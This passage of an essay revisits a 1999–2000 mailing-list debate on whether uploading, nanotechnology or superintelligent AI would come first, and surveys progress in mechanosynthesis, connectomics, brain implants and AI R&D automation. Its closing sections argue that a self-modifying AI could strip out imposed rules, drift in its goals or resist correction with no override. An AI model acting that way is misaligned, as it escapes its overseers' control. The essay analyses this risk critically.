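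He also objected to the comparison itself, because a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, whereas there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". Den Otter was right that a person under attack has a better chance of escaping from mindless machines than from a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky was right that a superintelligence might never attack. The risk of death is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance of failing to escape, so neither point alone shows which danger is greater. The goo also isn't really mindless in a war, since people are directing it. Yudkowsky said that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons, but most of den Otter's tricks are defences against stray replicators.

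### Whether an assembler helps uploading or AI more

John Clark and Eugene Leitl had argued over a related question on 25 July. In *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, Clark (1999) wrote that uploading would be "pretty straightforward" once nanotechnology existed. He saw no reason for ordinary people to wait another twenty years for it, since nanotechnology would make almost anything either dirt cheap or impossible. He thought nobody could tell whether AI or nanotechnology would arrive first, and he would be happy with either. If AI came first, he thought it would make sure nanotechnology followed soon afterwards.

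Leitl (1999), replying under the same title, disagreed. He thought people with nanocomputers could breed a superhuman AI from scratch much more easily than they could make an upload, because an evolved AI could make full use of the hardware. Uploading would also require either scanning a brain that had been vitrified (cooled to a glassy state without ice) with little damage, or running between a million and a billion nanomachines inside a living person's skull. He expected this to be hard for humans but trivial for an AI, though he added that the AI would probably have no interest in "doing our housework for us".

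The time needed varies greatly across the range Leitl gave. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each machine would have to replace 86,000 of them if there were a million machines, or 86 if there were a billion. If replacing a neuron took one hour, an invented figure, the whole job would take almost ten years with a million machines and less than four days with a billion.

Leitl had the better of this exchange. An assembler gives everyone the computers, but uploading also requires devices that are safe inside living tissue and a detailed understanding of what neurons do. Clark's point about cost concerns how quickly uploading would spread once it worked. Leitl assumes that evolving an AI is easy with enough computing power, which nobody had shown in 1999. His argument also weakens the four-year figure in Yudkowsky's schedule, because if uploading is that much harder than building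 nanocomputers, AI may well arrive after nanocomputers but before uploading.

### Where nanotechnology stands

The first assembler did not arrive in 2015. In January 1999, list member Hal Finney correctly predicted that nanotechnology would keep running into problems and stay twenty years away. At the time, players of an online forecasting game expected it in the early 2020s. Finney wrongly predicted the same for AI.

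Drexler defines an assembler as a machine that can bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). Nobody has built one. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) reports that, forty years after Drexler's book, researchers can make artificial molecular machines, fold DNA into programmed shapes, move individual atoms, and use AI to design proteins. A factory that combines such abilities remains a long-term goal.

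CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has come closest to an assembler's basic operation. Merkle, the source of the disputed 2040 date, has co-written work with its researchers. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface. The company reverses this arrangement by standing tall molecules on a surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule serves both as a tip for imaging the chip and as a tool that can donate atoms.

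In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used tools that each carried a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. They stripped two hydrogen atoms from the chip to mark a site, removed the iodine from a tool, switched off the voltage, and brought the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip and tool apart, the carbon pair stayed on the chip. They arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X and made four-atom chains by adding carbon pairs to ones they had already placed.

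Their success rates for the four steps needed to build two such chains side by side were between 84% and 97%, which gives about a 70% chance of completing all four. That is very good for single-molecule chemistry but very poor for manufacturing. The success rate over all 351 attempts was 93%, so a run of 100 operations would succeed about once in 1,200 tries unless the operators could repair mistakes. Even a speck of diamond one thousandth of a millimetre across contains well over 100 billion atoms. The experiments also took place at 4 K (−269 °C), and each tool delivered a single pair of atoms. The apparatus does not make more tools or copies of itself.

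Better tools can make these operations much more reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on bare silicon, the same tool left carbon behind in only 54% of attempts and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead, which limited them to about five operations in a row. They then made a tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of one germanium atom. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, including 100 at the less extreme temperature of 77 K, and the team later made patterns by removing about ten atoms in sequence. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that the company's experiments matter because they provide a small, growing set of operations that designed tools can repeat reliably, though they have not produced an assembler or a medical nanorobot.

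Work by other routes is further from placing every atom but closer to use:

- Researchers fold strands of DNA into sensors, drug carriers and templates for other structures. In *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, Dam (2026) reports that stability, scale, immune reactions and manufacturing still hold the method back.
- AI models design new proteins. One of them, BoltzGen, generates proteins that bind to a chosen biological target from scratch, according to MIT EECS's *open-source tools*.
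- At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports, an AI system moves single molecules to build materials with atomic precision.

### Whether anyone will build an assembler

Experts have disagreed about assemblers for decades. In 2003 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler answers that an assembler doesn't need fingers, because it only has to hold reactive molecules in the right position and let chemistry form the bonds. The Ottawa experiments partly support him, since the carbon pair bonds to the silicon and usually comes off the tool when the operators pull the tool and silicon apart. But the experiments cover only a handful of reactions, and a general assembler would need far more.

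Drexler is now optimistic for another reason. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed the main obstacle on the path he proposed in 1981, the difficulty of designing proteins. Proteins would form the first machines, which would help make better ones from other materials. He still says the chain of developments "remains long", with several further generations of materials and devices, and he expects AI to set the pace.

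Sceptics think nanotechnology will develop differently from Eric Drexler's vision. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who believed in that vision when he first wrote *Nanotechnology* (1995), said in a July 2026 update that molecular technology had developed along chemical lines, "wet, stochastic and dirty", and not because of stupidity or prejudice. The physicist Richard Jones takes a similar view in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*. He cites as a success the particles that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines, which assemble themselves and work in a way analogous to living cells.

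Even if the chemistry works, there is also the problem of speed, which the *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) gives as the argument against building things atom by atom. Its hoped-for solution is to use today's tools to make tiny machines that work in parallel, and to use those to make still smaller ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the field, found too little agreement on feasibility to know how useful policy research would be, and was highly uncertain whether faster progress would do more good than harm.

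An assembler probably won't come soon by human effort alone, but nobody seems to have shown that it's impossible. The sceptics' kind of nanotechnology might still be useful for uploading, since a device made of protein or DNA could perhaps record or stimulate a neuron without placing atoms mechanically. But such soft devices fall far short of den Otter's spaceships and food replicators.

### What a slow nanotechnology changes

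A delay in nanotechnology hurts the enhancement-first strategy most directly. Without neuron-sized robots, den Otter's argument for uploading by 2020 fails, the four years in Yudkowsky's schedule have not begun, and uploading has to rely on conventional scanning and implants. But nobody has to upload before a nanowar starts, and den Otter himself says a selfish person without that deadline should upload gradually.

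The slow progress of nanotechnology removes the most urgent argument for the AI-first strategy. Yudkowsky had said that anyone who declined to gamble on AI would die in a nanotechnological war, and for now that isn't true. Other dangers remain, and so do deaths from age and disease, but someone who wants AI in order to survive can spend longer making it safe than his 1999 dates allowed. The lack of nanocomputers hasn't held AI back, though, because conventional supercomputers passed his minimum of 10¹⁷ operations per second years ago.

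A person who expects to die before either technology is ready might have their brain preserved and wait. The more slowly nanotechnology develops, the longer they would stay in storage. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people who work in preservation whether Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "if it is ever developed", would be compatible with today's methods. Of 21 respondents, 8 thought this very likely for ordinary cryopreservation and 12 for a method that first fixes the tissue with chemicals. This is weak evidence that nanotechnology would succeed in repairing a preserved brain, because the respondents chose to work in the field and may have understood "compatible" in different ways.

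Slow progress in nanotechnology may also speed up once AI is good enough, as Clark, Leitl and Drexler all expected. If a friendly superintelligence develops nanotechnology, AI will have come first, as Yudkowsky wanted, and the machines for uploading will come with the nanotechnology. If AI remains a tool and a government uses it to build the first assembler, the weapons would follow three months after the assembler and uploading four years after it, according to the August 1999 schedule.

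## How hard enhancement and uploading are

Without nanomachines, enhancement depends on implants that surgeons can fit and brain maps that researchers make with microscopes. Den Otter's strategy could still work, because it relies on a series of improvements, each meant to be useful in itself and to make the next one easier. If they are, backers benefit along the way, and each success helps pay for the next step. Otherwise, gradual uploading is a huge project that produces little of use until the end, and it has to compete with AI companies that can sell every improvement they make.

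### What the list members expected

Brown had recommended implants because he thought uploading was far harder than most of its supporters realised. He thought that with implants, uploading would no longer be "an either/or proposition". His view assumes that a device that assists the brain is an early version of one that can replace part of it, which isn't true of every aid. Glasses, for example, help people see, but improving them doesn't lead to an artificial eye.

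Bryan Moss, another list member, doubted that anyone knew whether simulating a brain or connecting one to a machine was harder. He imagined a software engineer who thinks simulation is much harder and a neuroscientist who thinks the opposite, each believing that his own half of the job is the difficult one. Moss pointed out that an upload needs both, since a simulated brain also needs an interface to the outside world. He expected researchers to simulate brains in increasing detail for scientific purposes, but to be a long way from uploading even when the simulations ran in real time. He also doubted that making brains smarter would be easy, though he allowed that evolution might have stopped making them smarter for some trivial reason, such as the width of the pelvis.

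Den Otter was more confident. In March 2000 he granted that scanning might require some kind of intelligent AI, but he called the gradual version "just fancy neurosurgery", which surgeons could perfect in simulations and on animals. This comparison understates the job, because a neurosurgeon can remove or stimulate tissue without knowing what each cell in it does, while someone who replaces the tissue has to understand each cell's function well enough to build a substitute.

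In *>H: Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that human uploading "will take a transhuman", if only to handle the change from a brain's architecture to a computer's. He cited the neurologist William Calvin, who expected an uploaded person to have many kinds of problems. Engineers might avoid these by simulating every neuron in extreme detail, but Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a thousand times more computing power than the task intrinsically needed. He also argued that anyone with the technology to upload a person could easily use it to write a seed AI or destroy the world. A year later he said he wouldn't trust even the Sysop to upload him until it had become a Power.

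### The source of the 2040 date

Yudkowsky forecast that uploading would become possible in 2040, citing a paper by Merkle that he summarised as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". Den Otter read the paper and could not find that statement. He found a more conditional one, that people could determine the structure of the human brain given technology 10 to 20 years away, special-purpose hardware and a budget of about a billion dollars.

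Merkle's *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) is about using computers to analyse microscope images of neurons. Its abstract describes a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections as "only a few decades away". The wiring diagram it proposed would take three years to produce, and Yudkowsky came to think it would mainly be useful as a hint for AI researchers.

Den Otter was right about the paper, but the correction doesn't mean uploading will come sooner. A wiring diagram is only one part of an emulation, so a date for the diagram is at best the earliest possible date for a conventional upload. The paper was also too optimistic about the diagram. Technology 10 to 20 years ahead of 1989 would have arrived between 1999 and 2009, but by 2025 the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped in enough detail was about one cubic millimetre.

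### What an emulation requires

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model. An actual upload would also require someone to preserve the brain beforehand and check the model afterwards. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews developments since then, and counts a model as an emulation only if it produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. The report's counterexample is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer convincingly but will probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention.

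Some projects that sound like uploading don't meet this definition. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, and cannot distinguish single neurons. The model may be useful for research, but nobody could recover a particular person's memories from it.

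The table shows researchers' progress on maps detailed enough to show synapses, the junctions between neurons. The figures for fish, mice and humans are from 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Reproduce basic movement |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Predict neural activity in feeding and grooming |
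| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Simulate the cortex from partly inferred connections |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

### Scanning and tracing

To make such a map, technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The fly map published in September 2026 is the largest of a whole brain so far. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which helped lead the project, says it took 44 person-years of work (MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly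 central nervous system*). At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million person-years.

Human neurons are also harder to trace. In the cubic millimetre of human brain, researchers had fully corrected the tracings of only 104 of about 16,000 cells. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, puts the work at over three and a half hours per neuron, or about 300 billion hours for a whole brain.

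The post also estimates the time and cost of scanning. Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and about $100 billion. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under cheaper optical microscopes. The post's author expects the total to fall to about 16,000 microscope-years and perhaps $4 billion if engineers combine the method's best sample preparation with the fastest existing optics. Nobody has built that combination, but it would be a fairly ordinary large industrial project, and investors already put far more than $4 billion into AI.

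Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map, in 1986, to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030, which would bring a human map to about $86 billion. This is a bold extrapolation, because the cost halved about every five years between 1986 and 2025 and would have to halve about every nine months to reach $1 by 2030.

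### What a map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not be enough to run a brain. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that the diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry, so two synapses with different receptors can look the same.

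Recordings from a living brain could supply much of what is missing, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, half the neurons in the worm and 1% in the mouse, usually at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult. They propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but nobody yet knows how well rules learned from fish would apply to humans.

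Fly simulations have worked better than one might expect from such incomplete data. Mineault describes a 2024 model that gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection's strength by multiplying its synapse count by one constant. This crude model still reproduced some simple behaviours. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But the model could not form memories because it had no rules for changing its connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

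After the larger map appeared in September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games within days. Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". He looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find, and says most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. For example, the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track and hardly used its vision.

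Flies are also a favourable case for emulation because their brains vary little from one fly to the next and depend heavily on inherited wiring. The mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A generic model can therefore emulate a fly well, but someone who wants to be uploaded needs a model that reproduces what is particular to them, much of which they have learned.

A map of an animal's neurons can leave out much of what an emulation needs. Researchers published the map of the worm C. elegans's 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of it. The LessWrong post calls BAAIWorm the most advanced model of a whole animal. The model's connections are fixed, so it can move but not learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

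According to the post, an emulated human whose synapses couldn't change would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. To fix this, researchers have to find out how each kind of synapse changes over hours and days, but the microscopes that can see a synapse in enough detail destroy it, so researchers can observe each one only once. If the emulation's rules for these changes were slightly wrong, the effects might resemble those of long-term drug use, with altered learning, emotions and personality. Few people would choose to survive that way, whether or not the result would still be the same person.

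### Running and checking the model

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The Allen Institute and its Japanese partners have simulated a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer. The LessWrong post estimates that simulating a whole human brain in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly because the model needs so much memory. That is expensive for one person, but companies already own computing clusters of that size. Yudkowsky's thousandfold penalty for detailed simulation may have been about right, but hardware has improved enough to make up for much of it.

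It will be harder to tell whether the model is right. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard tests and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If a team scans a human brain and later discovers that it should have recorded another protein, it can't repeat the scan, because the brain no longer exists. The LessWrong post therefore recommends emulating at least one mouse, and probably many, before a human.

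Den Otter's animal tests would catch gross failures, such as a monkey that could no longer find its food, but a monkey can't report that its memories have become vague. The gradual method has an advantage here because a human patient could describe the effect of each replacement, and the surgeons could stop if something was wrong. The patient and surgeons might still miss an error that built up slowly.

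### Whether uploading needs a superhuman helper

None of this work obviously requires superhuman intelligence. It mostly requires more data, better equipment and a better understanding of synapses, and humans have obtained such things before when they had enough time and money. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expects human brain emulation to happen and describes it as "likely a few decades away". Yudkowsky's worry about the change of architecture has a modern equivalent in the rules by which synapses change. This is a reason to expect the work to be slow, but he gave no strong reason to think that humans could never finish it.

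His argument that an uploading laboratory could just as easily build an AI or destroy the world depended on the laboratory having nanotechnology. A laboratory that uses microscopes instead can't destroy the world. It might have the computers to train a powerful AI, but many companies already have those.

A superhuman AI would mainly save time, and only up to a point. The LessWrong post estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AI reaches human level in general, or possibly six months if nearly everything works the first time. The AI could design experiments and correct the maps very quickly, but chemicals would still need weeks to penetrate the tissue, laboratory-grown neurons would need months to mature, and somebody would have to emulate a mouse before risking a human. The post's author doubts that even a superintelligence could scan a living brain in enough detail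 without damaging it, but admits to not having thought hard about nanobots.

So Yudkowsky was probably wrong that humans could never develop uploading without AI. But if humans need thirty years and an AI needs one, a person's chance of uploading still depends heavily on whether a helpful AI appears first.

### Implants

Implants are much further along than emulation, at least for people with paralysis. Vance's *The Merge* describes Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in an accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about it. Before, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one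 for every 84 million neurons in his brain.

By November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, which companies use to seek approval for sale. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant gives people another way to control a computer but does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Other trials go further. Moran (2026) reports in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* that some participants control robotic arms and others have implants that decode the speech they are trying to produce.

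No implant is known to have raised a healthy person's general intelligence, and these trials aren't designed to do that. The participants have lost an ability, and the implants restore some of it. Arbaugh's implant would let a healthy person move a cursor, but probably no better than they could by hand.

Vance also describes the hope in Silicon Valley for "the Merge", in which people connect AI directly to their brains. This might spare them a lot of typing, but they would be using the same AI that everybody else can use on a phone. The AI would add to what a person can do without taking over any of the brain's functions, so if the brain died, the person would be no closer to surviving in software than someone who had used the AI through a keyboard.

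Apart from the engineering problems, brain surgery is slow to improve because it needs hospital facilities and regulatory approval. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that someone could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers, whereas enhancement by neurosurgery needs a complete hospital, imaging equipment and a laboratory to adapt devices originally developed for epilepsy. He was too optimistic about home computers, but he was right that the surgery needs a hospital. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial, even though its patients had a strong medical reason to accept the risk. Regulators are likely to require much more evidence before letting surgeons operate on healthy people who want to be smarter.

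### Genes

Genetic enhancement could raise intelligence without surgery, but it does very little for adults. The method closest to practical use is embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos by predicted traits. Some companies already offer predictions of intelligence. The expected gain is *i* × *r* × *s*, where *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to be above the average, *r* is the correlation between the prediction and the truth, and *s* is the typical spread in the genetic part of IQ among siblings. For the best of ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. If *s* is 7.5 points, a perfect prediction would gain about 11.5 points on average, and a prediction with a correlation of 0.3 would gain about 3.5.

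A gain of a few points would come too late for this purpose, though it might matter a good deal across a population. A child conceived in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and would be unlikely to be a trained researcher before 2052. An egoist like den Otter would benefit only if such children grew up to work on uploading while he was still alive or preserved.

Changing an adult's genes would avoid the wait but would be much harder. Intelligence depends on very many genetic variants, each with a small effect, and a treatment would have to change many of them in billions of neurons. Some variants probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them later might have no effect.

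### Do the steps lead to uploading?

Brown's argument depends on implants developing into uploads, but implant research and emulation research are still very different. Implants work in living people and connect to the brain at about a thousand points. Emulation researchers mostly study dead brains, because fixed tissue lasts long enough to be imaged under a microscope. A gradual upload has to combine the two approaches, because surgeons must learn what each neuron does while the person is still using it.

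Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, mostly in animals, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If the number of electrodes in human implants grew as fast, going from Arbaugh's 1,024 electrodes to one per neuron would take about 67 years, until around 2091. A few well-placed electrodes can sometimes replace many, but a gradual upload would also have to send signals back into the brain, and all this equipment would have to fit inside the skull without damaging brain tissue.

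Implants are therefore useful at every step, at least to patients, but they don't yet make it much easier to replace neurons. The companies learn how to place electrodes safely and interpret brain signals, and Moss was right that an upload would need some of that. An implant that took over the work of a damaged part of the brain, such as a region needed to form memories, would be better evidence for Brown's view. A series of such devices, each replacing a larger region, would closely resemble the path he described.

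Each brain-mapping project, by contrast, makes the next one cheaper, but a map of a fly's or mouse's brain doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Such maps may help scientists and patients, and that may be enough to sustain funding. Someone hoping to be uploaded has to wait until the whole effort is finished, and the research leads most directly to scan-and-copy uploading, which den Otter rejected.

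### Whether AI speeds this up enough

AI already helps a great deal with tracing neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a Google tool called PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that speed, a whole human brain would take about 18 billion hours, compared with 300 billion in the earlier estimate. If later tools need no human help, companies could run as many copies as they could pay for, and tracing would stop being the bottleneck.

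AI also lets small teams do work that once needed large ones. Two days after the new fly map appeared, a graduate student at Georgia Tech had used GPT-6 Astra to make a simulated fly move around in Minecraft, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). But programming isn't the hardest part of enhancement or uploading. AI can't make up for measurements that nobody has taken, and it does less to shorten animal studies and human trials than to speed up programming.

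More money would help with those. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the LessWrong post puts the field's annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. So a single donor could make a noticeable difference, which supports den Otter's instinct to back the neglected option. The key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggest that a few hundred million dollars might be enough to capture everything faithfully in brains of under a million neurons, perhaps within the decade. But the next step up, the mouse, has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly.

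The LessWrong post predicts human-level general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If emulation is a few decades away, it would still trail AI by roughly the 20 years that Yudkowsky claimed in 1999. According to the post, spending on the scale of AI investment could bring emulation sooner, but probably no one will spend that much in time.

AI could make uploading arrive before strong AI only if it could compress decades of brain research into a few years without becoming strong AI itself. This could happen if AI progress stalled, or if governments stopped it at about today's level and let researchers keep using existing systems. Such a pause would suit den Otter very well. Without one, each improvement in AI that brings uploading closer probably brings strong AI closer too, and strong AI is already nearer.

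## Whether strong AI comes first and spares people

Betting on strong AI helps a person only if the AI arrives while they are alive or preserved, and then keeps them alive. These two chances need separate estimates because the same development can raise one and lower the other. For example, a breakthrough that brings strong AI five years closer makes it more likely to arrive before uploading, but leaves researchers five fewer years to make it safe.

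### When strong AI arrives

Yudkowsky's target of 2010 and his forecast of 2020 both passed without a self-improving AI. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but could do almost nothing to help design its successor. Progress since then has been very fast. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, and AI companies now use their models to develop new ones.

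Whether this already counts as strong AI depends mostly on how far the models can improve themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has studied this from outside the companies. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

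By November the signs of progress were stronger, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that models' abilities in AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

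According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its AI twice as quickly as last year. Outsiders can't check how much of this speedup is due to AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret that evidence.

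A company that works twice as fast is still some way from a machine that improves itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's list in which Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, so people presumably lead most of the rest. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program rewriting its own code. Today, a company's staff and models improve the next model together, so strong AI may arrive without everyone agreeing on when it did.

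Forecasts of when strong AI will arrive vary, and many come from people who want to stop it. In January, Colbourn (2026), who wants a global treaty, put the chance of human-level AI in 2026 at 10%. Forlini (2026) reports a claim by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill us all by 2030. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is less specific. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

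If the chance of strong AI is the same every year, the chance that uploading arrives first is easy to calculate:

| Yearly chance of strong AI | Uploading takes 10 years | Uploading takes 20 years | Uploading takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

MIRI's phrase "moderately surprised" fits the rows for 5% and 10%. In those rows, uploading comes first between 4% and 21% of the time if emulating a human brain takes about 30 years, as the Allen Institute's "few decades" suggests. Yudkowsky was probably right that strong AI would come before uploading, though his dates were wrong. The top row applies if AI research is expected to stall soon, and it gives den Otter's plan about an even chance of being ready in time.

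### Why the odds were a coin flip

Den Otter and Yudkowsky had the same two reasons for calling a superintelligent AI's motives a coin flip. The first, as Yudkowsky put it on 13 March 2000, was that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. A mind that can rewrite itself will remove any rule it has a reason to remove, so programmers can't make a hostile AI safe by adding prohibitions.

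The second was that nobody knew whether advanced minds acquire motives of their own. Some force might push every sufficiently intelligent mind towards the same ultimate goals, as evidence pushes people with different opinions towards the same facts. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers would then have no influence over the outcome. If no such force exists, a mind should keep the goals it started with, a tendency he called momentum.

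People might survive or die under either possibility. Goals that all minds converge on could be kind or lethal, and Yudkowsky accepted the lethal case. He wrote that if he and den Otter were superintelligent and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. With momentum, survival depends on whether the programmers can give the AI good goals that stay fixed.

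The range of 10% to 70% also came from this reasoning. On 18 March, Yudkowsky argued that a Sysop with stable goals that its programmers could specify would be a win. Anyone who put the chance of a win below 10% would have to be more than 90% sure that either all advanced minds converge on hostile goals or nobody can give a mind stable goals of their choosing. He thought nobody knew enough to be that sure.

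The argument for the 10% floor doesn't work, because the chance of avoiding both obstacles can fall below 10% even when neither is close to certain. If each has a 70% chance of existing and they are independent, the chance that neither exists is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Yudkowsky did consider the obstacles together, but he asked whether the product of their probabilities was above 90%. That product is the chance that both exist, but either one alone is enough to kill everybody.

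The lower bound on the plan's chance of success falls further when more things have to go right. The programmers must also want an AI that is good for everyone, describe what they want correctly, and finish before someone less careful does. If five independent conditions each have a 60% chance of holding, all five will hold only 8% of the time. Someone can therefore be unsure about every step and still give the whole plan a very low chance of success.

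His ceiling of 70% rested partly on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe looks empty although intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere. Astronomers might expect to see the results if civilisations regularly built superintelligences that served them, but a superintelligence that had killed its makers could spread through space just as visibly. The universe may look empty because few civilisations build superintelligences, or because superintelligences tend to stay at home, and we could infer little about their motives from either explanation.

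### Den Otter's objections to the Sysop

The Sysop relied on momentum to keep following its instructions. Den Otter accepted that it might work at first, but compared it to a government that gives every citizen a brain implant to monitor and correct their behaviour, which most people on the list would have hated. Yudkowsky replied that governments do badly because evolution made humans corruptible, and that an all-knowing AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women.

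Den Otter's more serious worry was that the Sysop would change. Yudkowsky had said that if it didn't turn against people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that the Sysop might experience a few hours as thousands or millions of years, plenty of time to "mutate beyond recognition". Three days later he added that the longer anything exists, the more chances there are for it to go wrong.

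More opportunities for failure don't necessarily make it certain. If the Sysop had a 10% chance of turning hostile every year, people would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years. But if the chance were 10% in the first year and halved every year after that, they would have about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. Yudkowsky expected something like the second pattern because he thought there was only a finite amount to discover about basic goals, so a fast mind would soon finish revising its own. The drawback is that a fast mind would also get through the dangerous period before anyone could intervene, and the system would have no override.

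Yudkowsky answered den Otter's worry about a glitch by saying that intelligence opposes Murphy's law, and that a self-improving AI should teach itself to overcome programming errors and even faulty hardware. Den Otter agreed, provided the programmers got the basics right. That is a large condition, because an AI can fix a mistake that stops it from reaching its goals, but has no reason to see a mistake in the goals themselves as wrong. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by building an AI that understood the wishes behind its instructions well enough to recreate any instructions he forgot. This plan required the AI to care about what he meant, which is the hard part of the problem.

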